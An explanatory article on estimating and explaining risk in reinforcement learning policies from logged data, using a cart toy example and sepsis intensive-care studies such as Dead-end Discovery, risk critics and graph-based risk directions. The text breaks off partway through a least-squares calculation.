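# Explaining risk in reinforcement learning policies from logged interaction data

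## What does it mean to explain the risk in a learned policy from a log?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave from the consequences of its actions. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, communication networks and finance among the fields where it has worked. Most modern agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why the agent acts as it does or when it is close to failure. This matters far more in an intensive care unit or a car than in a game of Go. The person in charge may want to know only how close the present situation is to failure and which of its measured features make it so, rather than have a full account of the agent's behaviour. Often the only data available to answer these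 questions is a log, a fixed record of what some earlier agent or person did and what happened next.

### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in a *state* and takes an *action*; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a state as a set of features f₁, …, fₙ, each with its own range of values. A *state feature* is one measured quantity, such as a car's speed or a patient's blood pressure. A *transition* is a single move from a state, through an action, to the next state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

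A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every action. A *value function* scores a policy by the rewards to come:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The value function V^π(s) is the expected sum of future rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Q^π(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π.

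### A cart near an edge

A toy example with no randomness makes these terms concrete. A cart rolls towards the edge of a platform. Its state has two features, the distance d to the edge, which is a whole number up to 3, and the speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2. The agent has three actions. Braking lowers the speed by 1, holding leaves it unchanged, and accelerating raises it by 1, but the speed always stays between 0 and 2. The cart then moves towards the edge by a distance equal to its new speed. If it reaches or passes the edge, d becomes 0 and the cart falls.

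The fall ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. A *fatal state* is one in which the episode has ended in the failure that counts as the risk. For the cart, that is any state with d = 0. This table gives the result of every action in each of the nine other states, written as (d, v).

| State | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
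| (3, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | fall |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | fall | fall |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | fall |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | fall | fall |
| (1, 2) | fall | fall | fall |

In the last row, (1, 2), the cart has not fallen yet, and braking is the best thing it can do. But braking only reduces its speed from 2 to 1, so it still moves one step, and it falls because it has only one step of room. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, call a state a *dead end* if the bad outcome follows with probability 1 whatever anyone does next. Their dead ends are conditions of intensive-care patients from which no treatment leads to survival. Davoodi and Komeili (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*,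 use the word "supercritical" for the same idea. The cart has no other dead end, since it can brake to a stop from each of the remaining eight states.

The cart also shows how a value function depends on the policy. Suppose the fall gives a reward of −1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. A policy that always holds takes the cart from (3, 1) to (2, 1), then to (1, 1), and over the edge on the third move, so V(3, 1) = 0.9² × (−1) = −0.81. Under a policy that always brakes, the cart stops at once, so the same state has a value of V(3, 1) = 0.

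### The log and the logging policy

A log of the cart would be a list of transitions. One line might hold the state (3, 1), the action "accelerate" and the next state (1, 2), and the following line might hold (1, 2), "brake" and a fall. Nobody can add lines later. The *logging policy*, called the "behaviour policy" in much of the literature, is whatever chose the actions in the log. It can be an earlier agent, an agent that acts at random, or the doctors in a hospital. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) allows for the logging policy being unknown.

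The *explained policy*, whose risk is in question, may be quite different from the policy that produced the log. Suppose the cart's log came from a careful driver who always brakes at speed 2, while the explained policy holds its speed there. The log then has no line that starts in (3, 2) with "hold", so it contains no direct evidence that holding speed there leads into the dead end. Levine and colleagues call questions about untried actions counterfactual queries, or "what if" questions. An engineer with a simulator could quickly answer this one by trying the action.

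People settle for logs because they often can't try a policy out, most clearly when it would treat patients. Fatemi and colleagues note that legal and ethical limits stop doctors from experimenting with alternative treatments, and Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would find it hard to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, let alone a partly trained one. But hospitals do keep records of what doctors gave and how patients fared. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such research, describes the OVISS study of 2025, in which Kalitmouttou and colleagues trained a model to time the start of vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and estimated that the odds of death would have been lower (an odds ratio of 0.81) if the model had set the timing.

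Vehicles raise the same difficulty, because a car that learns by trial and error would make its mistakes on the road. Cheng and colleagues add industrial control, where interaction with the live system can be costly or risky. For example, the operator of a data centre's cooling plant can hardly let an untrained policy experiment with the temperature of working servers. A policy learned from recorded data has apparently already been used in a production data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Zhan and colleagues of energy savings of 14–21% from that policy.

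### What exactly comes from the log

"From a log" is ambiguous because the log can supply data for training the policy, for building the model that explains it, or for both.

Using a log to train a policy is called *offline reinforcement learning*. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it to learn a steroid dosing policy from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and checked the policy on a second database, eICU-CRD. This training produces only a policy, so it doesn't tell a doctor why a particular patient is in danger.

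When the log is used to build the explanation, the policy being explained can come from any source. Davoodi and Komeili trained a simulated two-legged walker by ordinary trial and error, recorded its transitions during training, and built their explanation model, a graph of the logged moves, from that record. They then used the same model to examine three versions of the agent from different stages of training. In another test, set in a small grid world, the log came from an agent that moved at random. In a third, they used intensive-care records, so the logging policy was the clinicians' own practice, and they say they were explaining the risks of a human agent. They prefer a simulator in which an agent can explore, but their method requires only a set of recorded transitions and a definition of which states count as failures. It doesn't require access to the policy's network or a policy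 trained on the log.

Both uses can occur together. A hospital could learn a dosing policy from its records and then fit a risk model to the same records. Any gap in the records would then affect both the policy and its explanation, which is a good reason to distinguish the two uses.

Davoodi and Komeili's model can explain any agent, but it gives two agents in the same state the same explanation. They call the model environment-specific and agent-agnostic, and they compute an explanation from the current state and the logged moves around it. At (3, 2), an agent that always brakes will never fall and one that always holds will fall in two moves, yet both get the same explanation of their danger. "The risk in a learned policy" therefore has a somewhat loose meaning here, because the policy matters only through the states it leads the agent into. Other estimators also account for the policy's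 future choices.

### Local and post-hoc explanations

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining these agents and finds no agreed way to sort this research, but two distinctions appear nearly everywhere.

Explanations differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes a whole policy, such as "this agent brakes whenever it nears the edge." A *local* explanation covers one state or decision and its surroundings, such as "here, at distance 2 and speed 2, one more move at this speed means a fall." Davoodi and Komeili choose local explanations because a model that is very complicated as a whole can still be simple near a single decision. However, a local explanation for (2, 2) may be wrong for (3, 0).

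The other concerns timing. Some policies are readable by design. "Accelerate if the cart stands at distance 3, otherwise brake" is a complete policy for the cart, and it's easy to see that it never causes a fall. A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training by a separate method, which leaves the policy unchanged. A neural network could behave exactly like that one-line rule, but nobody could tell by reading its weights. The usual argument for post-hoc methods, which Davoodi and Komeili repeat, is that readable policies tend to perform worse on hard problems and lose their readability when they are made more complex to catch up. The argument against is that a separate explanation can misdescribe the policy, whereas a rule that *is* the policy cannot, although it may still leave open how dangerous a state is.

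### Why risk is a different question from choice

Most of this research is about why the agent chose an action. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they target the policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and he has no category for the danger of a state.

Explaining a policy's action is different from explaining its outcome, because a feature can strongly affect the action without affecting the outcome. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the car turns right because the sign points right, so the sign explains the car's behaviour. But turning left would lead to the destination by a route of the same length, so the sign does not affect how far the car travels.

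The mismatch is reversed for the cart. Suppose the agent brakes in (1, 2). Someone explaining the choice might say that the agent brakes because the speed is high, which is true but of no use, since the cart falls whichever of the three actions the agent takes. Explaining the risk means starting from what can go wrong from this state and identifying which features affect it. In (1, 2), both distance and speed do. One unit less speed would put the cart in (1, 1), and one unit more distance would put it in (2, 2). It could still brake to a stop from either state.

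Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*: the methods they survey mainly explain why a decision is best for reward, while theirs explains why an action is safety-critical. They sort states into four classes. In a *safe* state every action carries low risk, in a *critical* state some actions carry too much, in a *dangerous* state all of them do, and in an *unsafe* state the failure has already happened. For the cart, (2, 0) and (3, 0) are safe, six states are critical, (1, 2) is dangerous, and d = 0 is unsafe. One of their examples closely resembles the cart. A vehicle at position 3 has an obstacle ahead at position 7, and only braking counts as safe because the gap is under 5 metres. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, where even braking ends in a collision within two steps. The main difference is that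 Rieder and colleagues assume a model of the environment with its probabilities filled in, much like the cart's table, whereas someone with a log has only the cells that the logging policy visited.

A log may be more useful for identifying risky treatments than for finding the best one. Fatemi and colleagues argue that identifying the best treatment for a patient requires knowing the future outcomes of all possible treatments. No hospital record contains all of those outcomes, but it can be enough to warn against a treatment that patients in similar states received it and did badly. The warning still depends on what the logging policy tried. Davoodi and Komeili include this dependence in their definition by counting a state as supercritical when no *known* policy avoids failure from it. For example, suppose a log shows that whenever a cart was in (2, 2), the driver either held its speed or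 accelerated. Every recorded continuation ends in a fall, so under this softened definition (2, 2) is as hopeless as (1, 2), although braking once would have led to (1, 1) and braking again would have stopped the cart.

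## How can risk be estimated when nobody may experiment?

An attribution divides a risk estimate among the state features, for example by assigning most of the cart's danger to its speed and the rest to its distance from the edge. If the estimate is wrong, every share is wrong too, so the risk must be estimated first. When nobody may experiment, that estimate has to come from the log. Its definition must also specify what the agent does next, because the danger of a state depends on those actions.

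### Whose future actions count?

One example is the chance that the cart at (3, 1) falls within two steps. In this example, an agent picking among the three actions at random produced the log, and the policy being explained always accelerates.

With the best actions, the chance of falling is 0, because the cart can brake to a stop. The random agent has three equally likely first moves. Braking leads to (3, 0), where no single action causes a fall. Holding leads to (2, 1), where one of the three actions causes a fall, and accelerating leads to (1, 2), where all three do. The random agent's chance of falling is therefore (0 + 1/3 + 1)/3 = 4/9. The policy that always accelerates goes to (1, 2) and then over the edge, so its chance is 1.

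Each state therefore has three risks, one under the best future actions, one under the logging policy and one under the policy being explained. This table gives the chance of a fall within two steps for four states.

| State | Best actions | Logging policy (random) | Explained policy (always accelerates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 1/9 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 0 | 4/9 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 8/9 | 1 |
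| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of column determines what an attribution can find. The explained policy falls within two steps from every state, so neither speed nor distance affects its risk. The best-action column varies almost as little. It distinguishes the dead end, but it is 0 both for a cart at rest far from the edge and for a cart at (2, 2), which only immediate braking can save. The random column rises gradually, so an attribution can divide the risk between speed and distance, but the column describes an agent that perhaps nobody intends to use.

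Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, found the same flatness in hospital data. They trained an agent on records of septic patients to choose among nine treatments every hour. The estimated values of the nine treatments were close together while a patient was stable and spread apart as the patient got worse. They attribute this to each value assuming the best treatment from the next hour onwards. The next decision can undo a mistake in a stable patient but may not in a critical one.

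The best-action risk is also a lower bound on the other two. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines V_h^π(s) as the probability that a policy π ever violates a safety limit from state s, and V_h\*(s) as the lowest value that any policy can reach. If V_h\*(s) is high, every policy is risky from s, but even when it is low, the explained policy may be as risky as the cart that always accelerates.

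### The risk critic

The simplest estimate of risk is the fraction of logged visits to (3, 1) that ended in a fall within two steps. This estimates the logging policy's risk, but it works badly for any other policy because only the runs that match that policy are useful. The random agent accelerates twice in a row one time in nine, and it would match a given sequence of ten actions one time in 59,049.

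A *risk critic*, often called a cost critic, gets round this by learning from single transitions. Let c be 1 for a transition into a fatal state and 0 for any other. An episode can contain only one fall, so the sum of c over an episode is 1 if the cart falls and 0 if it doesn't, and the expected sum is the probability of a fall. The risk critic is this expected sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π, with the usual discount factor γ:

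Q_c^π(s, a) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

Everything after the first term is γ times the same quantity, measured from the next state s′ and the next action a′. The equation therefore becomes

Q_c^π(s, a) = E[c₁ + γQ_c^π(s′, a′)]

which is the Bellman equation, the basis of most value learning, with cost in place of reward. Nobody can compute the expectation without the environment's probabilities, but every line of the log is a sample from them. For a logged move from s through a to s′, the learning target is

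y = c + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_c(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If s′ is fatal, the episode is over and the target is just c = 1. Training moves the estimate Q_c(s, a) towards y for one line after another, usually by shrinking the squared difference. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, start from this form of critic for both reward and cost.

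The critic learns one of the three risks, depending on how a′ is handled. Weighting the next actions by the explained policy, as above, gives that policy's risk. Using the logged next actions gives the logging policy's risk. Replacing the sum with the minimum over a′ gives the best-action risk.

Two logged lines are enough to estimate the risk of the policy that always accelerates. One shows the cart accelerating from (1, 2) and falling, so the target for that line is 1. The other shows it accelerating from (3, 1) to (1, 2), so the target is 0 plus the risk of accelerating in (1, 2), which is again 1 (taking γ as 1). The two lines can come from different runs, so the log need not contain a run that followed the policy throughout. But it must contain an acceleration in (1, 2). Otherwise, the critic's estimate for that action is only a default value or the network's extrapolation, a problem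 that gets worse as the log gets sparser.

The discount factor also needs care, because a discounted critic mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. With γ = 0.9, the cart from the earlier example that always holds its speed gets a risk of 0.81, even though it is certain to fall. Setting γ to 1 restores the probability, but then the random agent has a risk of 1 in every state, since it will eventually accelerate at the wrong moment. An undiscounted probability is informative only if episodes end or someone fixes a horizon, as with the two-step limit above.

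### Dead-end Discovery

A stay in intensive care ends in discharge or death, and Fatemi and colleagues built their method, Dead-end Discovery, on this fact. It estimates the best-action risk from a log, using two copies of the same decision process that differ only in their rewards. In the first copy, a transition into a bad ending gives a reward of −1. In the second, a transition into a good ending gives +1. All other transitions give 0, and neither copy discounts future rewards. The optimal value function of the first copy, Q_D, lies between −1 and 0, and that of the second, Q_R, lies between 0 and 1.

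The rewards add up to −1 for every course that ends in death, however long it takes, and to 0 for every course that ends in recovery, so the expected total is minus the probability of death. Q_D is an optimal value function, so it gives the expected total when later treatments are chosen to make death as unlikely as possible. Therefore −Q_D(s, a) is the minimum probability of death after action a in state s, and 1 + Q_D(s, a) is the maximum probability of recovery. A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every action.

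Fatemi and colleagues also split this minimum probability into three parts:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the chance that the action leads directly to a dead end, and F_D is the chance that it leads directly to the bad ending. M_D is the chance that neither happens but the patient dies later despite the best treatment throughout.

Suppose the cart's brakes randomly fail one time in five, and braking then has the same effect as holding. At (3, 2), a failure takes the cart into the dead end (1, 2), so P_D for braking is 0.2, and F_D is 0 because the cart can't fall on this move. If the brakes work, the cart reaches (2, 1), where it falls only if they fail twice in a row, with a probability of 0.04. M_D is then 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the minimum probability of a fall is 0.232.

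Fatemi and colleagues use these quantities to derive a rule that any policy should choose action a in state s with probability at most 1 + Q_D(s, a). The rule is meant to ensure that if an action leads to a dead end or an immediate bad ending with probability λ or more, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. If a treatment does so 80% of the time, a policy should pick it at most 20% of the time. This works because M_D can't be negative, so −Q_D is at least P_D + F_D, which is at least λ, and 1 + Q_D is therefore at most 1 − λ.

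Taken literally, the rule can be impossible to satisfy. At (3, 2) with the unreliable brakes, it limits the probability of braking to 0.768. Holding and accelerating both lead into the dead end, so their limits are 0. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, but these limits add up to only 0.768, so every policy breaks the rule, even one that always brakes, which is plainly the right choice. With 25 treatments, the limits will usually add up to at least 1, unless nearly all of the treatments are close to hopeless. In the hospital study, the method uses thresholds and warning flags instead.

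Fatemi and colleagues first tested the theory in Life-Gate, a toy grid world with walls, "life gates" and "death gates". The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it observes only its position. In ordinary squares, a drift pushes it to the right 40% of the time. In a marked zone, which the agent can't tell from the rest, its actions have no effect. At every step there, it moves right towards a death gate with a probability of 70% and otherwise stays where it is, so the whole zone is a dead end, though the agent may take a while to die. The researchers trained both value functions and stopped before the learning had fully converged. Thresholds of −0.7 for the first function and 0.7 for the second still separated the dead ends from most other squares, and the few errors came from the unfinished training. The test supports the mathematics, but identifying dead ends is much easier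 when an agent can explore a small grid than when only a hospital's records are available.

### Warning flags in hospital records

Fatemi and colleagues then tested the method on the records of 19,611 septic patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the intensive-care database introduced earlier. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records held 44 variables, averaged over four-hour periods, and 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. A single set of readings doesn't fully describe a patient, so a recurrent neural network first compressed the history of readings and treatments into 64 numbers, which served as the state. Two further networks then estimated Q_D and Q_R.

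When every episode ends in either recovery or death, the exact Q_R is 1 + Q_D. The second network therefore serves as a check on the errors of the first, and the method flags a treatment only when both values fall below their thresholds. The red-flag thresholds are −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R. The yellow flag, a more sensitive early warning, uses −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's state, the method applies the same thresholds to the median values over all 25 treatments.

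These thresholds are far from the Q_D of −1 that a dead end requires. A red flag corresponds to an estimated minimum risk of death of about a quarter, and because of the median, some treatments in a flagged state may still look acceptable. The training also included extra copies of the last transitions before death to make up for the small number of deaths. This tends to raise the estimated risk of death, so the estimates are better understood as scores than as calibrated probabilities. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to treat a red flag as a mathematical dead end.

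They tested the flags on the 20% of patients held out of training. The table shows how many patients had a red flag at various times before death or discharge. Red flags for survivors are false positives.

| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged, died | Treatment flagged, survived | State flagged, died | State flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
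| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The headline result for 24 hours, 12.2% with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, is for red flags on treatments, while the one for 48 hours, 2.7% with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, is for red flags on states. Both results show that red flags are rare among survivors, but they are not common among patients who died either. Four hours before death, nearly four in five of those patients had no red flag on their state.

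These figures don't establish that the flagged treatments are detrimental, although Fatemi and colleagues call them that. In a hopeless state, every treatment has a low value, even a harmless one. Since 10.6% of the dying patients were in a flagged state at 24 hours, many of the 12.2% may have had a treatment flagged only because they were already so ill.

A second analysis lined up 151 patients by the moment of their first flag. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments given scored clearly worse than the best five of the 25 treatments. Better treatments might have been available, but this gap isn't independent evidence that they would have helped, because the scores for the untried treatments come from the same networks that raise the flags.

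Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate how sensitive Dead-end Discovery is to specific features of the records, which is its most important limitation for explaining risk. A doctor gets a flag and a risk score but doesn't learn which of the 44 variables are responsible. This is hard to find out because the risk networks take the 64 compressed numbers as input and never receive variables such as blood pressure directly.

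Nanayakkara and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time in their sepsis model and measured how much the estimated values changed. Inferred cardiovascular states and compressed laboratory results ranked near the top. But the measure averages absolute changes across states and treatments, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a higher or lower reading would be worse for a particular patient.

### From the average to the tail

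Q_D is an expected value. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue that an average can be too optimistic when the worst outcomes matter most. Their version, DistDeD, estimates the whole distribution of the total reward after each action and then uses only the low-reward end.

The measure they use comes from finance. For a chosen share α, the *value at risk* is the α-quantile of the distribution, which cuts off the worst α share of outcomes. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of those outcomes, so α = 0.1 gives the average of the worst tenth. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the expected value. CVaR can never exceed the expected value, so replacing Q_D with it never lowers the estimate of risk, and the rule that limits a policy's probabilities still holds.

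The effect is easy to work out exactly in this case, because without a discount the total reward is either −1 or 0. If the probability of death is p, then

CVaR = −min(1, p/α)

With α = 0.1, braking at (2, 1) with the unreliable brakes has a p of 0.04 and a CVaR of −0.4. Holding there has a p of at least 0.2 and a CVaR of −1, the same as for certain death. CVaR flags danger earlier than the plain probability, but it ranks dangers in the same order until p reaches α, and above that it gives them all the same value. With perfect estimates, CVaR would therefore add no information about which states are worse. A network trained on a finite log may not learn this two-point distribution, so the result can differ in practice.

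Killian and colleagues made a second change, a penalty known as conservative Q-learning. Ordinary training tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log, and the penalty lowers those values. A lower Q_D means a higher risk, so the penalty makes these actions look more dangerous.

They compared the two methods on 6,188 septic patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. According to their summary, DistDeD warned 10 hours earlier on average. Some of that lead follows directly from DistDeD's use of a measure that is never above the average, and DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier by a very similar amount. A fairer comparison measures, across all thresholds, how well the flags separate patients who died from those who survived. The usual score for this is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

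| | Expected value only | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

The top left cell is the original Dead-end Discovery and the bottom right is DistDeD. The 20% improvement that Killian and colleagues report is the relative gain from 0.663 to 0.791. Either change alone achieves more than four-fifths of that gain. The penalty does so without a distribution or a tail measure, which suggests that much of the original method's weakness was its optimism about untried treatments.

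A distribution of outcomes also doesn't show how uncertain the model's estimates are. Nanayakkara and colleagues separated uncertainty about the outcome from uncertainty in the model. For patients who later died, their outcome distributions had one peak for survival and another for death as early as 48 hours before death, and the second peak grew as death approached. To measure the model's uncertainty, they trained several networks on resampled versions of the log and compared their predictions. The predictions varied more once a patient began to deteriorate, partly because such states were uncommon in the records, so a risk estimate may be least reliable when people need it most.

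### Can this state stay safe?

More recent work on offline safe reinforcement learning, which trains policies from logs under safety limits, often replaces the probability of failure with a yes-or-no test of whether any policy can stay safe forever from a given state. A state that passes is called *feasible* or *viable*. Every state is either viable or a dead end if outcomes are deterministic, but when chance is involved, many states fall between the two. For example, a cart at (3, 2) with the unreliable brakes may survive, but no policy can guarantee it.

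Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, estimate feasibility with a *hazard critic*. An ordinary risk critic adds up future costs, so several small violations can outweigh a large one. A hazard critic measures the worst single violation ahead, assuming the best actions. Its learning target is

y = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′))

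Here h(s) is −1 if the state is safe and 25 if it violates the limit, and V_h(s′) is the estimated hazard of the next state. A state counts as feasible if its hazard is 0 or less. For the cart in (1, 2), the next state is a fall with a hazard of 25. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 25 = 22.4, far above the feasibility threshold of 0.

The best actions here are the best ones in the log. Taking a minimum over all possible actions would favour those whose hazard the network has underestimated because nobody tried them. Keswani and colleagues instead fit V_h(s) with an asymmetric loss, which brings it near the low end of the hazards of the logged actions. The result lies between the risk of the best action and the risk of the logging policy.

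Wang and Zhang object to the discount in such critics because it shrinks the differences between values as the horizon grows, so the threshold of 0 no longer marks the exact boundary of the viable states. Their alternative, MoViL, starts with all states that are currently safe, then narrows this set layer by layer. Each later layer keeps only the states from which some action leads to a state in the previous layer, until almost nothing changes. For the original cart, the first layer holds the nine states short of the edge. The second removes only the dead end (1, 2), and the process then stops because braking always keeps the cart within the other eight.

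With a log, MoViL can check only the recorded moves. A classifier keeps a state if it estimates that the logged actions lead safely into the previous layer at least 10% of the time. States with a long enough recorded safe run are also kept. MoViL therefore assesses viability only with the actions that the log supports. Like Davoodi and Komeili's softened definition, it would classify (2, 2) as not viable if no driver in the log had braked there.

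One experiment tested MoViL on a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle. An independent numerical solution of the car's equations gave the true set of viable states, against which the results could be checked. MoViL learned from 200,000 logged transitions and misclassified 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as unsafe. A competing method with a discounted hazard critic classified no unsafe states as safe, but it misclassified 5.52% of the safe states as unsafe. Few real logs sample the dangerous states as thoroughly as this one, which had starting positions all over the area, extra ones near the obstacle, and steering that was either random or at the limits.

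Tao and colleagues use recorded trajectories to estimate the worst cost within a fixed number of steps. To identify dead ends this way, which they call "potentially unsafe" states, they have to assume that disaster follows within a known number of steps. The assumption holds for the cart, which falls one step after entering (1, 2), but seems less likely to hold for a disease that takes weeks to kill. They also train the critics to overestimate the cost and underestimate the reward of unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

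Keswani and colleagues and Wang and Zhang both report that their policies met the safety limit on every task they tried, in simulated robotics and driving. As Keswani and colleagues point out, the limit applies to the average cost of an episode, so a policy can meet it while still violating the constraint in some states. Meeting the limit shows that a risk estimate helped to train a fairly careful policy, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right in any given state, which a local explanation needs.

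### When the log has only one label per run

All these methods need to know which transitions were unsafe, but many logs record only that a supervisor stopped the run at some point. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, turn this one label into a cost for every step. They train a recurrent network to predict from the steps so far whether the run will end in a violation. The cost of a step is how much the prediction rises at that step, and a correction at the end makes the costs add up to the original label.

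Suppose the cart accelerates from (3, 1) to (1, 2), then brakes and falls. If the network predicts 0.8 after the first step and 0.95 after the second, the acceleration receives 0.8 of the blame, and the braking receives 0.15 plus a correction of 0.05. Most of the blame has moved from the last action to the one that made the fall unavoidable.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a hazard, using 5,000 logged episodes for each. Policies trained on the inferred costs committed roughly a fifth as many violations, without a statistically significant loss of reward. On the highway, a critic trained on the raw labels put nearly all the cost at the moment of the violation. With the inferred costs, the risk grew steadily as the car approached other traffic.

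The inferred costs are statistical rather than causal. The prediction rises when a situation resembles earlier ones that ended badly, whether or not the latest action contributed. The costs also divide blame among the steps of a run, but not among the features of a state.

These costs can also mislead when used to explain risk. Redistribution preserves the total cost of a run, which is enough for comparing policies, but it changes the cost remaining partway through. In the example, the cart in (1, 2) has a remaining cost of only 0.2, although it is certain to fall. A risk critic trained on the inferred costs would therefore estimate a fairly low risk at the dead end. The network's running prediction, 0.8 at that point, would be a much better risk estimate for an attribution to divide.

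## How does a graph of logged transitions show which features raise risk?

Davoodi and Komeili explain risk without a risk critic, which gives a number for each state but no reasons for it. They turn the log into a directed graph, find the parts that lead only to failure, fit a very simple model to the part around the current state, and use the model's weights as the explanation. The method is easiest to follow with discrete states like the cart's, because each state can have its own node, whereas continuous states have to share nodes with their neighbours.

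### From the log to a marked graph

The first four steps run once for the whole log, and the last three run again for every state that someone wants explained.

1. Create a node for every distinct state in the log.
2. For every logged transition from s to s′, draw an edge from the node of s to the node of s′.
3. Mark the nodes of fatal states as risky.
4. Mark any other node as risky if all of its exits lead to risky nodes. Repeat until nothing changes.
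5. Start at the node of the current state, follow the edges forward for up to n steps, and collect every node on the way, including the first.
6. Label the risky nodes 1 and the others 0, and fit a linear model that predicts the label from the state features.
7. Read off the weights. They form a vector g, the *direction of risk*, along which the fitted risk rises fastest.

Suppose an agent acted at random from many starting states, long enough for the log to contain all 27 moves in the cart's table. A fall ends at (0, 1) or (0, 2), depending on the speed, so the graph has 11 nodes. It has only 21 edges because different actions from the same state sometimes lead to the same next state.

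Step 3 marks the two falls, (0, 1) and (0, 2), as risky. In the first round of step 4, the algorithm also marks (1, 2), a dead end because both of its exits lead to a fall. The second round marks nothing more. The node (2, 2) stays unmarked because it has an exit to (1, 1), which has an exit to (1, 0), where the cart can stand still.

Step 4 matters because a state can look harmless even when failure is already unavoidable. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes this problem in a simulated gas turbine, where too much fuel sets off a "humming" that can damage the machine. Many states with an acceptable reward led inevitably to damage. The paper already used the word "supercritical" for states from which no policy can guarantee safety. This class is wider than the dead ends, as the example of the cart with unreliable brakes will show.

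### Why a standing cart needs an edge to itself

Step 2 includes moves that start and end at the same node. Davoodi and Komeili describe edges only between different nodes, and this small difference ruins the result for the cart.

At (1, 0), the cart is at rest one step from the edge. Braking or holding leaves it there, and accelerating sends it over the edge. Without the self-transition, its only exit leads to a fall, so step 4 marks it as risky. Then (1, 1) has no safe exit left, and neither does (2, 0), whose only exit to a different node leads to (1, 1). The marks spread to (2, 1) and (2, 2), then to (3, 0) and (3, 2), and then to (3, 1). All 11 nodes end up marked as risky, including the one for a cart at rest three steps from the edge, so the marks can't show which features raise risk.

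With self-transitions, (1, 0) still has an exit to a node that isn't risky, namely itself, so the cart example includes them. The problem with leaving them out is probably less visible in a simulated walker that never stands perfectly still, but it would matter for any system in which doing nothing is the safe choice.

If someone stopped recording a run before it ended, its last recorded state may have no outgoing edge. The condition "all of its exits lead to risky nodes" is then trivially true, so an implementation should require at least one exit before it marks a node.

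### Fitting the direction of risk

For the cart at (3, 1) with n = 2, the first step of the search reaches (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The second adds (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Including (3, 1), there are eight nodes, and three are risky.

Davoodi and Komeili fit a linear classifier, which looks for a straight boundary between risky and safe nodes. Ordinary least squares is easier by hand, so the example uses that. Over the eight nodes, the average distance is 1.5, the average speed is 1 and the average label is 3/8. Writing a for the weight of distance and b for the weight of speed, the least-squares conditions are

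10a − 4b = −3.5

−4a + 4b = 2

Adding them gives 6a = −1.5, so a = −0.25 and b = 0.25. The constant that fits the averages is 0.5:

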